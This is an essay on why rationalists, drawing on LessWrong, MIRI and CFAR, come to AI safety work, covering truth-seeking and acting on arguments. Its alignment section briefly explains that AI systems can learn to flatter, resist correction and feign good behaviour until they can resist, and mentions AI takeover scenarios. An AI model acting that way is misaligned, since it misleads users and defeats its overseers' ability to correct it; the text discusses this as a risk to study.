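# Truth-seeking, serious argument and intellectual challenge as rationalist motives for AI safety work

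## The rationalist community, effective altruism and epistemic communities

The rationalist community is a movement of people who try to improve how they form beliefs and make decisions. It grew in the late 2000s around the website LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who works outside academia. Its members meet online and in local groups in many cities, with the highest concentration in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many people who now work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, came to the subject through this community. Its stated ideals are intellectual: seek the truth, act on arguments you cannot refute, and work on hard problems. None of these is, on its face, about helping people, whereas members of the neighbouring effective altruism movement come to AI safety from a wish to do good.

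Rationalists use the word "rationality" in two senses, which the Wikipedia article *Rationalist community* sets out. Epistemic rationality means coming to true beliefs about the world. Instrumental rationality means acting so as to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so that a competent burglar can have plenty of it. For the first sense the community's usual standard is Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis H. Someone who thinks a hypothesis 10% likely, and then sees evidence four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, should move to about 31%. (The movement has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Its members are mostly empiricists.)

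### From the Singularity Institute to LessWrong

Yudkowsky wrote about AI before he wrote about rationality. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The mission was based on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to improve its own design might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky's early publications, such as *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), dealt with the goals that such a machine ought to have. On his website he now disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*.

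The rationality writing began in November 2006, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson launched a group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes its theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky's posts from 2006 to 2009 make up what rationalists call the Sequences, long series of short essays on evidence, self-deception, probability and the misuse of words, which he meant people to read in order. In March 2009 he moved them to a new site, LessWrong, which the EA Forum describes, in the site's own early phrase, as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". By 2011 the Singularity Institute claimed that LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month and local chapters in more than two dozen cities. Two other bodies of writing widened the audience.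 Yudkowsky published a long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, between 2010 and 2015, and a quarter of respondents to a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers had found the site through it. Scott Alexander, an early regular on LessWrong, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021.

Three organisations matter for what follows. The Singularity Institute sold its annual conference at the end of 2012 and soon afterwards renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For years it mainly produced research on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what a reasoning agent is. In a comment under the institute's 2025 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), an employee speaking only for themselves called that research a clear success. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and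 2021 had been the right bet but had come to essentially nothing. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began inside the Singularity Institute, ran workshops that taught individuals thinking techniques. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and also Lighthaven, a venue where the community gathers. LessWrong had declined so far by 2016 that some users pronounced it dead, and a new team took it over in 2017.

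### What the founders wanted from the Sequences and CFAR

The AI mission came six years before the first rationality blog. The order alone proves little, because Yudkowsky could have had two separate interests. He introduces himself on his website as wearing more than one hat, one for human rationality and one for AI. The founders' own statements are better evidence of how the two are related.

In 2011 Yudkowsky explained that his long-term goal was still for intelligent life of human origin to survive and thrive without losing its values, and that he still thought self-improving AI was the best means. He had spent several years trying, without success, to get other people involved. He concluded that he had to go back and teach the basics people needed before they could follow the advanced arguments. On this account, the Sequences were meant to teach those basics. They included scope insensitivity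 (people's concern for a problem hardly grows with the number of people it affects), the affect heuristic (people judge a thing by how it makes them feel) and expected utility (the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability). Without these, he thought, an audience would always prefer a charity with an appealing picture to one that worked on AI. He added that the Singularity Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he started explaining the basics.

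The Singularity Institute's own planning document is consistent with Yudkowsky's account. It lists LessWrong among the institute's achievements and resolves to cultivate the site and "the greater rationality community as a resource". The institute hoped to use them to recruit supporters, to solve problems collaboratively, as LessWrong's users had already done in decision theory, and to build a larger pool of critical thinkers from which to hire and raise funds. Elsewhere the plan calls the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent. A year later, in the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute counted LessWrong as part of twelve years of "movement-building". Both accounts warrant some caution, because an organisation addressing its donors has good reason to present a popular website as part of its plan, and Yudkowsky was looking back on essays he had finished two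 years before. But the accounts are consistent with each other and with the dates.

CFAR's case is more mixed. According to an account quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find out how to overcome that. The institute ran a rationality "minicamp" and a longer boot camp that summer, and its 2011 plan proposed handing such training to a separate organisation so that the institute could concentrate on research. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* dates the new body to 2012 and lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders. MIRI provided the original money, according to *The Happiness Code*, a January 2016 article in the New York Times Magazine.

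Yet CFAR offered the public help with ordinary life. *58 minutes with Julia Galef*, a magazine profile, describes founders who wanted to apply rationalist principles to everyday decisions, with techniques such as "goal factoring", breaking a goal into smaller pieces. The staff seem to have had different motives. One of the people who ran CFAR in its early years later recalled that the 2012 camps had included a class or two on AI safety, that the official programme then dropped the subject, and that AI risk remained a substantial motive for some staff but apparently not for others, including Galef. That motive influenced this person's choices about whom to admit, and made them want to keep Bayes' theorem in the curriculum because it might help people follow the argument about AI.

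In December 2016 CFAR made the connection with AI safety official. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) described the change as a move from favouring no particular cause to a partial focus on AI safety. Salamon disliked that wording and proposed "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", though she admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say it. Read strictly, the slogan contradicts itself, because it values rationality both for its own sake (final value) and for what it brings about (instrumental value). A more charitable reading draws on the view of CFAR's leaders that work on AI safety suffered less from a shortage of supporters than from poor collective thinking. If so, people who bias their thinking in favour of the cause will serve it badly, and people who care about thinking well whether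 or not it helps may serve it best.

The plan worked as recruitment. CFAR (2025) counts about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, each four and a half days long. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, written as the organisation was reviving after some five quiet years, CFAR estimates that roughly 1,900 guests attended its programmes of that length or longer. It says that some of them went on to work at MIRI or to help found the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk. In a fundraising post, it also calls itself a major co-creator of the rationalist and AI safety movements. None of this shows what the recruits cared about. One workshop alumnus wrote in 2016 that they fully supported rationality as a project but were very sceptical of much of MIRI's AI work, and that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR looked separate from MIRI. The founders may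 have wanted the ideals for the sake of the mission, but people who learned the ideals from them could adopt those ideals without the mission.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, counting everyone's interests equally. It took shape during the 2000s and got its name in 2011. The philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill shaped it most. Its adherents consider how much good they will do when they donate or choose careers, and they focus mainly on global health, animal welfare, and threats to humanity's survival, including AI.

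The rationalist and effective altruism (EA) movements share much of their history. In 2011 the Singularity Institute still described an "optimal philanthropy" community as sympathetic to its goals but distinct, and hoped to build relationships with it. LessWrong was then one of the few places to discuss such ideas. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong; by 2020, when EA had its own forum and organisations, the figure was 8.2%. The introduction to Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, the collected edition of the Sequences, presents the essays as a source of ideas for LessWrong, MIRI, CFAR and substantial parts of the EA community. Funding also connects the movements. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, CFAR had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, and over $1.6 million from the Survival and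 Flourishing Fund, which had also given LessWrong more than $1.5 million. However, *Rationalist community* cites the journalist Ellen Huet's observation that some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. Rationalist and EA motives are hard to tell apart because a safety researcher who reads LessWrong may well hold both sets of ideals.

### The alignment problem

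AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system to score well on a measurable stand-in, and a capable system may find ways to score well that nobody wanted. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter. People notice and correct the fault in a weak system. The greater worry is about systems more capable than the people overseeing them. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, since a corrected system would no longer pursue that goal, and it might behave well until it could resist successfully. Most technical alignment work tries either to give systems the right goals or to detect the wrong ones in time. Specialists disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety*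 (2024), takeover by an unaligned AI was the most common account of how AI could cause an existential disaster, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Some of the experts rejected assumptions behind the takeover story, and some worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human power.

### Epistemic communities

People who work on such a problem want governments and companies to listen to them, and political scientists have a concept for groups of experts in that position. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from different disciplines. What they have in common is four things:

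1. principled beliefs, shared normative beliefs that give the members a value-based reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out how possible policies connect to desired outcomes;
3. notions of validity, the group's own criteria for weighing and validating knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, a set of common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably from a conviction that human welfare will gain.

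Haas was trying to explain how states come to cooperate. The usual explanations began with power and the interests states already had, but he pointed out that governments often do not know what their interests are on technical questions. The special issue's cases include nuclear arms control and the ozone layer, where officials could only partly estimate the consequences. They turned to specialists, who interpreted physical or social processes for them rather than just supplying raw data, and officials used those interpretations to work out what their state should want. Where specialists gained lasting positions in ministries and international secretariats, their outlook could become established policy.

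This is why scholars of international cooperation ask what values a group of experts shares as well as what it knows. Haas held that a community's advice reflects its broader worldview. Two groups could agree on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere and still give different advice if only one thought there was a duty to protect future generations from ultraviolet light.

The founders of the rationalist institutions wanted humanity to survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than itself. Anyone who shares that wish has a reason to work on AI safety, and good habits of thought are a means to that end. But the ideals the community teaches are these habits of thought, and it is unclear whether they give someone without that wish a reason to choose AI safety over chess or number theory.

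## Truth-seeking and the reasons given for it

Truth-seeking means aiming at true beliefs and following the habits and social norms that people expect to produce them. It is the most general of the rationalist ideals. Whether it can lead someone to AI safety depends on why they want the truth. Yudkowsky's essays give several reasons for wanting it, and these are hard to reconcile.

In *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which concerns choices. In his example, someone believes that a bookcase stands against the wall, goes over to get a book, and is disappointed to find no bookcase. The decision to go made sense given the wish to read, but the belief was false. In the opposite failure, which is just as ordinary, a person knows where the bookcase is and wants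 very much to read, but spends the evening scrolling on their phone.

Probability theory is the mathematical standard for epistemic rationality, which concerns beliefs, and decision theory is the standard for instrumental rationality, which concerns actions. Probability theory rules out, for example, the judgement that Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz, because P(A) ≥ P(A and B) for any A and B. Yudkowsky says that the goals of action can be anything you care about, including other people, and that a person's life project can be self-sacrifice. Instrumental rationality therefore allows altruism but doesn't require it.

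### Three motives for wanting the truth

Yudkowsky wrote *Why Truth?* (2006) to answer readers of Overcoming Bias who had asked why anyone ought to seek truth. He thought the answer had practical consequences, because a person's reason for wanting truth determines which habits of thought count as good and which questions come first.

Curiosity is the motive Yudkowsky admires most. A curious person chooses questions by how much they appeal, and may prefer a hard question with poor odds of success because it is more fun. Yudkowsky doesn't think curiosity is irrational just because it is an emotion, since he considers an emotion irrational only if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on careless ways of forming them. But he warns that curiosity may fade before anyone has checked the answer, as when people long before the ancient Greeks were satisfied by campfire tales of gods and heroes.

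Someone with a practical motive for seeking truth should instead rank questions by the expected utility of the answers, which depends on how much the choice matters and how likely an answer is to change it. Suppose someone wants chocolate milk. The local shop is five minutes away and has it with probability 0.7, while a shop fifteen minutes away in the other direction always has it. Trying the local shop first means an average walk of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 11 minutes, since after a failed trip the shopper has to come back and set out again. Phoning ahead cuts the average to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 minutes, saving three minutes. If the local shop always had the milk, the call would have no practical value, even if the shopper were curious about the answer.

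Yudkowsky defends the practical motive for seeking truth, and his only complaint is that it may seem impure. Practical aims provide an outside check on reasoning, because if an aeroplane crashes, somebody reasoned badly. He credits this kind of feedback, more than curiosity, with putting humanity on the path of science. The check is weaker for the worst forecast in AI safety. Engineers can learn from a crash, but this disaster would leave nobody to learn from it, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from less capable systems.

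The remaining motive is morality, the belief that seeking truth is noble, or that society needs it so much that everyone has a duty to do it. Someone who is curious about what is behind a curtain just looks, but someone who feels a duty to look will probably think that others should look too, and scold those who shut their eyes. Yudkowsky does not reject the ideal, but he is suspicious of this motive because people can learn bad habits of thought as duties. He warns that a moral duty to be rational has "all the dreadful degrees of freedom of an arbitrary tribal custom". His example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who stays calm even when that is inappropriate and gives precise but badly wrong probabilities, such as a 2.234% chance of survival when the ship survives nine times out of ten. Many people think rationality requires them to behave this way. If they then get a wrong answer, instead of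 learning from the mistake, they protest that they followed the rules.

He admits that he cannot do without duty entirely. Anyone who wants to avoid a bias has to start with a deliberate rule against it, and that rule becomes a habit slowly, if ever.

He describes how duty goes wrong in *The Meditation on Curiosity*. A person who examines a belief out of duty wants to *have investigated* it. They think of an objection, answer it, do the same with a few more, and stop once they feel they have done enough, still confident enough to keep their old plans. A curious person looks wherever the inquiry seems most likely to change their mind. Yudkowsky recommends a rule of probability theory as a corrective:

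P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The probability you now give to a hypothesis must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Someone who is 70% confident that advanced AI is dangerous should therefore not expect, on average, to be more confident after reading the next article. If they can foresee the change, they should already have made it. But the rule cannot make anyone want to read the article. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can produce curiosity by willing it, and that sometimes a person has only a vow to seek the truth.

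In *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, a short tract from 2006, Yudkowsky likewise puts curiosity first and ranks a "burning itch to know" above a solemn vow. The other virtues include giving up beliefs readily, holding welcome and unwelcome claims to the same standard, arguing honestly, and testing ideas by observation. Neither kindness nor concern for humanity is among the twelve. Under scholarship, however, he writes that the art of rationality must have a purpose other than itself or it will collapse into infinite recursion, though he does not say there what that purpose should be.

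### A cause that matters more than rationality

Yudkowsky returned to the question of purpose in January 2008 in *Something to Protect*, arguing that people become good at rationality only when they care about something else more. He bases this argument on a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average. Many people still prefer certainty, and some of them believe that being rational means preferring certainty. These people cannot discover their error by asking "am I being rational?", because their standard of rationality is itself wrong.

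Suppose that the person's daughter is one of the 500, and nobody knows which one. The safe option gives her an 80% chance of living and the gamble gives her 90%. A parent has a strong reason to compare these odds and to reject any idea of rationality that leads to the safe option. Pride in being rational will not provide the same reason, since the pride attaches to the mistaken idea. Davis writes in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Something To Protect* that someone who only wants a certificate of rationality has every incentive to cheat.

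The evidence for this is thin. Yudkowsky recalls that he grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational, which made him better than average at it, and that he went further only once he had something terribly important to do. This is only one person's memory of himself. He also argues that science defeated authority because its technology worked, not because it sounded more reasonable, but that supports a claim about societies better than one about individuals. Attachment can also damage judgement. A frightened parent may do the arithmetic, or may spend the family's savings on a quack cure. The daughter example is persuasive partly because the probabilities are given and the calculation is easy, and neither is true of AI risk.

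In the comments under the essay, one reader called valuing anything more than rationality a terrible idea, because rationality would then lose whenever the two conflicted. The essay contains a partial answer, since Yudkowsky writes that you should never deliberately believe a useful false statement, however much you value usefulness. He adds that nobody becomes an adept rationalist without caring about truth for itself, just as few master composers can hate music. He calls the relation between the two loves "complicated" but doesn't explain it further.

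Yudkowsky also left his own cause out of *Something to Protect*. When a reader asked what he was using his rationality for, he replied that including the answer would have turned the essay into propaganda. In a later essay he said it was humanity's future, a goal he named again in 2011. He insisted, though, that the idea of having something to protect is not tied to any one cause. In *Something to Protect* he makes fun of people who choose an altruistic cause the way they choose curtains, and suggests that someone who learns to multiply lives by probabilities may recognise a drastically important cause when they meet one. This is the closest the essay comes to deriving a cause from good thinking, but it is not very close, because the multiplication moves only people who already care about the lives.

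### Truth as an end, a means or a constraint

These essays support three readings of truth-seeking. Truth may be a *final value*, worth having for its own sake. It may be a *means*, worth having because accurate beliefs help people get the other things they want. Or it may be a *constraint* on how anyone may pursue any goal, which rules out self-deception even when it would help.

People who hold these views should behave differently when a false belief would pay. A commenter under *Why Truth?* raised the case of a job applicant. If she believes that she is likelier to get the job than she really is, she may come across as confident at the interview, and so improve her chances. Someone for whom truth is only a means should accept the false belief if it is the cheapest way to get the job. Someone who values truth for its own sake will count the false belief as a loss, but could decide that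 the job is worth it. Someone who treats truth as a constraint will refuse, and look for another way to calm down. (Another commenter advised asking how the false belief helps. The interviewer cannot read her mind, so the belief presumably works by changing her manner, and the next thing to find out is whether something other than a false belief could do that. The commenter allowed that self-deception might still turn out to be the easiest method, and a cheap one.)

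The readings also differ over which questions to ask. A person who values truth for itself will happily spend a year on a problem with no practical use, which a person who values truth as a means would consider a waste. A commenter in a LessWrong thread revisiting the definition of rationality took the second view, holding that the only good reason to care about accurate beliefs is that they help you achieve your goals. The constraint rules out an AI safety researcher exaggerating a probability to raise money, or a chess player lying to herself about why she lost, but it doesn't determine what either of them should work on.

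*Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, a post addressed to effective altruists, defends something close to the constraint. It argues that people who do not actively pursue truth have too little contact with reality to be meaningfully described as having goals, let alone achieving them. This is an argument from usefulness, but it supports a general rule, because people who have started to deceive themselves are poorly placed to judge which deceptions are safe. Someone who cares only about results might therefore do best to make no exceptions. The post reports that many people disagree, or agree in the abstract but put other things first when it matters.

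Yudkowsky's texts contain all three readings. In another version of *Why Truth?* he calls curiosity his most foundational motive, which supports the final-value reading, while *Something to Protect* subordinates the art of rationality to a cause. The constraint reading fits both texts best, because only it allows a person to put a cause first and still refuse every useful falsehood. It is also the least likely of the three to lead anyone into AI safety, since the goal has to come from some other motive.

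### From private thinking to public argument

The Sequences and the early CFAR workshops treated rationality as something an individual practises. Over the following decade many rationalists came to see truth-seeking as something people do together. The blogger ozymandias describes this change in the series that includes *Taking Ideas Seriously (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* (2025), and calls the account opinionated.

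On this telling, the change began with a failure. The Sequences appeared when psychologists were reporting that tiny cues governed behaviour, such as people walking more slowly after reading words like "bingo" and "Florida". Anyone who knew about such effects might hope to resist them. But many of the findings failed to replicate. Scott Alexander had observed as early as 2009 that the Sequences had not made their readers noticeably more successful. By 2014, people who had attended CFAR workshops routinely said that the main benefit was socialising with other alumni.

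Rationalists responded by learning to find the flaws in published studies, such as small samples and selective reporting. A person who publicly criticizes a bad study improves other people's beliefs as well as their own. Other people can also help correct biases, because a friend can often see that you are being unfair to someone when you cannot. The blogger connects the change with a shift in influence from CFAR, which trained individuals, to Lightcone, which runs places where people argue. The virtues that matter most in such places are social: describing an opponent's view accurately, admitting the weak points in your own, and giving and accepting criticism.

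All this rests on the premise that people who argue with each other about their beliefs will end up more likely to believe true things than false ones. The blogger grants that beliefs also spread because they are flattering, easy to understand or held by someone charismatic, but claims that argument favours truth when other things are equal, and that nothing else does so reliably. Private convictions contradict one another, an authority can assert anything, and force works equally well for any doctrine. It follows that silencing people through censorship, dismissal, social exclusion or any means other than argument makes the whole group more likely to be wrong.

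The blogger reports objections to open debate from several political directions. The neoreactionary writer Mencius Moldbug held that open debate drifts to the left whether or not left-wing ideas are true. Some people on the left reply that intolerant people will use tolerance to destroy it. Others think that class and material interest determine what people believe, so argument distracts from organising. A more practical objection is that some speech drives other speakers away. If the first speaker says that women are bad at abstract thought, a woman is unlikely to speak next, and the debate misses what she would have said.

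Status also distorts argument. *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, a critical post about effective altruism, says that anyone can post on the movement's forum but that not every voice gets equal treatment. It also questions how confidently young writers without advanced degrees discuss subjects that scholars have long studied. The blogger concedes that harsh criticism from a famous member gets a warmer reception than the same criticism from a stranger. But effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure prizes for criticism of their own work, and the blogger, who long held unpopular views about AI, cannot remember losing anyone's goodwill over them.

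The objection from status seems more damaging than the political ones, because the premise depends so heavily on "other things being equal". Ten people who learned to think from the same essays may share the same mistakes, and then a debate among them corrects little more than one of them could correct alone. Prizes for criticism help only if some of the critics learned to think from other sources.

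### From examining AI risk to working on it

Truth-seeking explains fairly well why someone would examine the claim that AI might destroy humanity. Curious people are drawn to the claim because it is strange and hard to settle. Knowing whether it is true also has practical value, because a person who came to believe it might change careers. Someone who accepts truth as a constraint should neither dismiss the claim because it sounds like science fiction nor accept it because their friends do. Seeking truth in a community also made people more likely to encounter the question. Newcomers to LessWrong found people already arguing about AI, largely because the founders had introduced the subject, while an equally curious person in another circle might never have come across it.

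It is harder to explain why they stayed. Yudkowsky writes in *Twelve Virtues* that curiosity seeks to annihilate itself, since a curious person wants an answer and stops being curious on getting one. Suppose a truth-seeker investigates and concludes that the risk is 10%. They want their estimate to match the actual risk, whether that is 10% or 1%. Safety work is an attempt to lower the risk from 10% to 1%, but an accurate estimate would satisfy their desire for truth equally in either case.

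A lover of truth could reply that extinction would end human inquiry, and that this is reason enough to prevent it. The reply has some force, but it makes the value of humanity's survival depend on its usefulness to knowledge. If machines replaced people and discovered far more than people could, the lover of truth would have little ground to object. Few people who fear extinction seem to fear it because of the loss to knowledge.

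One early reader of *Why Truth?* gave a more familiar reason for seeking truth, saying that knowledge had huge but indirect value because it could help humanity survive. This reader believed that humanity needed a great deal of help to survive the century, that a safely designed AI was the best chance of getting it, and that nobody yet had all the knowledge needed to build one.

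## Taking arguments seriously

Taking arguments seriously, or "taking ideas seriously" as it is usually called on LessWrong, means letting an argument you find sound change your beliefs and conduct, even when its conclusion is strange. Someone who examines the case for AI risk and finds nothing wrong with it still has to decide what to do about the conclusion. Most people can agree that an argument is interesting, or even that it seems right, and then go back to what they were doing, but rationalists admire those who act on it.

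*Taking Ideas Seriously*, LessWrong's short definition of the term, contrasts the habit with keeping ideas in separate compartments. A scientist may think carefully about evidence at work but never think to apply the same standards to religion or politics. A post titled *What I mean by the phrase "taking ideas seriously"* splits the ideal into two steps, revising every other belief that the new idea bears on and then acting on the revised beliefs. Someone who comes to believe that animals suffer may fail at the first step by never asking what that implies about eating them, or at the second by concluding that they ought to be vegan but still eating meat.

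### Gullibility, contrarianism and tiny probabilities

Gullible people also change their minds when they hear an argument, but they don't check it first. Yudkowsky's essay *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* models this checking on mathematical proof, where a reader accepts or rejects each step whether or not they like the conclusion. For example, the harmless-looking step from xy = xz to y = z can fail when x = 0. If y = 4 and z = 17, it turns a true statement (0 = 0) into a false one (4 = 17). A careful reader therefore rejects any proof that relies on this step, even if they already believe the conclusion.

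Arguments about the future are less certain than proofs. If an argument has ten steps, and each is 90% likely to hold given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Taking that argument seriously means giving its conclusion about that much credence, unless there are other reasons to believe it.

Contrarians like a conclusion better because most people reject it. Someone who takes arguments seriously should be as ready to return to the conventional view after a good rebuttal as they were to leave it. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, because different groups find different views strange. Scott Alexander points out in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Similarly, believing in AI risk in 2010 took some independence of mind in most places, but very little at a LessWrong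 meetup.

Taking arguments seriously also differs from letting tiny probabilities of vast stakes dominate every choice. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and claims to have the power to save 10³⁰ people in return. Suppose you give this claim a probability of one in 10²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is then 10¹⁰, so anyone who follows expected utility wherever it leads should pay. A LessWrong reader once jokingly offered to cancel any such offer twice over for anyone who turned it down. At these probabilities, anyone can invent an equal and opposite promise, and no evidence favours one over the other. A person can take arguments seriously and still distrust the multiplication when the inputs are such guesses.

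Even the people who best follow this ideal make exceptions. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, the simulation argument (that we may well be living in a computer simulation), or the doomsday argument (that humanity will probably end fairly soon, since otherwise we would be living improbably early in its history). He also says he has never met anyone who fully accepts these arguments and lives accordingly.

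The probabilities that people give for AI risk are usually much larger than those in Pascal's mugging. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and that he soon more than doubled the figure. A person may think his estimate is much too high, but people wouldn't normally call a patient a victim of Pascal's mugging for worrying about a 5% chance of dying from an operation.

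### People who changed careers

Rationalists often cite this ideal to explain why they became concerned about AI risk early. They say the argument sounded like science fiction, but they looked for the mistake, could not find one, and refused to set the matter aside.

Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, told a story of this kind in *Connecting Your Beliefs*. He came across I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion on LessWrong, and wrote that it "ran me over like a train". He saw that an intelligence explosion followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that one was likely if scientific progress continued. He already thought, from reading David Hume and the moral psychologist Joshua Greene, that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values. He put his other projects on hold and spent a month reading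 nearly everything Yudkowsky had written. The Singularity Institute accepted him as a visiting fellow, so he quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley, where the institute later hired him.

One reader asked what evidence could justify devoting a life to a possibility because of a single paragraph in ordinary English. Another replied that the paragraph had served less as evidence than as a way of showing Muehlhauser where his beliefs were inconsistent. This is a good defence of the speed of his conversion, because people can notice in a moment what beliefs formed over years imply, but it doesn't show that the beliefs were right. A third reader added that consistency matters less than accuracy. Physicists keep both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two conflict, because each describes part of the world well.

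Nate Soares, who is now president of MIRI according to Hachette Book Group, took longer. In *On saving the world* he describes growing up Catholic and asking his priest, on his eighth birthday, what he could do for the Lord. The adults made a fuss of him, which confused him. They said they had instructions from the creator of the universe, yet they sang hymns once a week and raised money to rebuild the church. He concluded that many people hold beliefs they are unwilling to act on.

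He still distrusted such people after he lost his faith. At about fourteen, he was appalled by what he learned about American government and resolved to save the world. He spent most of the next decade trying to design better political institutions. By then he was a software engineer at Google and was also building a website to teach clear thinking. His research for the site kept leading him to the Sequences. He recognised Yudkowsky's method of teaching the basics first because he was using it himself. When he understood that the basics were leading up to AI, it felt like having ten years' worth of wind knocked out of him.

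Soares was not persuaded immediately. He knew that he had learned of the danger from Yudkowsky and was probably biased towards Yudkowsky's view of it. He also worried that he might be taking up a second big problem only because it was bigger than his first. So he reconsidered the question from the beginning, wary of neat stories and arguments that work only by raising the stakes. This took many months, and by July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

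Both men wrote their accounts after the fact, for an audience that admired people who follow arguments. *Limits to legibility* suggests that one process in the mind may reach a conclusion while another supplies the justification, so refuting the stated argument would not change the conclusion. A person might move to Berkeley because the people there were clever and welcoming, and sincerely remember moving because an argument persuaded them. There is also a selection effect, because people who gave up their jobs for an argument that turned out to be bad are less likely to write about it on LessWrong.

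### Believing a risk without feeling it

Carlsmith first heard of AI risk at a picnic in 2013. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the man who had brought it up did not laugh. After more conversations and reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, he thought the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but the risk still did not feel real. He could imagine burnt cities when he thought about nuclear war, but for AI he could only try to imagine tiny robots. Late one night he asked someone at the institute where he worked how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

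Many of the people he met while working on the problem had also been convinced by explicit reasoning, while their gut still expected life to go on as normal. Carlsmith at first took this mismatch as a warning that the reasoning might be wrong, and he still thinks it can be. But he came to give his gut less weight on this question, because people's guts are poor at anticipating things unlike the present. Young men who go to war may know that some of their friends will die and yet not expect it in any way that would affect their mood. Almost everyone knows that they will die, and if it doesn't feel that way, that is hardly evidence that they won't.

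He also thinks the gap distorted his numbers. In 2021, he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these imply that if such AI arrived, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. When he tried to imagine facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant.

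The averaging rule from *The Meditation on Curiosity* implies that Carlsmith's estimate should already have reflected any fear that he could foresee and thought reasonable. The rule also limits the chance you can give to a large rise in your estimate. Suppose you are at 5% and think there is a 60% chance that you will one day be at 10%. Your average future estimate is then at least 0.6 × 10% = 6%, which contradicts the 5%. So you can never give more than a 50% chance to your estimate doubling, or more than 10% to its rising tenfold. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled soon after he published it. He allows that he may have received worrying new evidence, but thinks it may be simpler to admit that the first number was wrong.

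A person's future fear is not always a good guide. Carlsmith says that someone with a phobia of flying knows the plane will seem likelier to crash once they are on board, but should not raise their estimate today for that reason. He calls whether to trust one's future reactions a matter of judgement, and he tends to trust his future self because it will have seen more.

Taking arguments seriously is demanding. Many people who worked on AI risk before there were any impressive AI systems had to act on a conclusion they did not feel in their gut. But Carlsmith warns that people who tell you to ignore your gut may be trying, knowingly or not, to get past a useful defence.

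### Epistemic learned helplessness

Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends this resistance to arguments. It begins with a friend who complained that too few people have the basic skill of believing arguments. In the original version, the friend was in business and could not find anyone to hire who had it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that the skill would be disastrous for most people.

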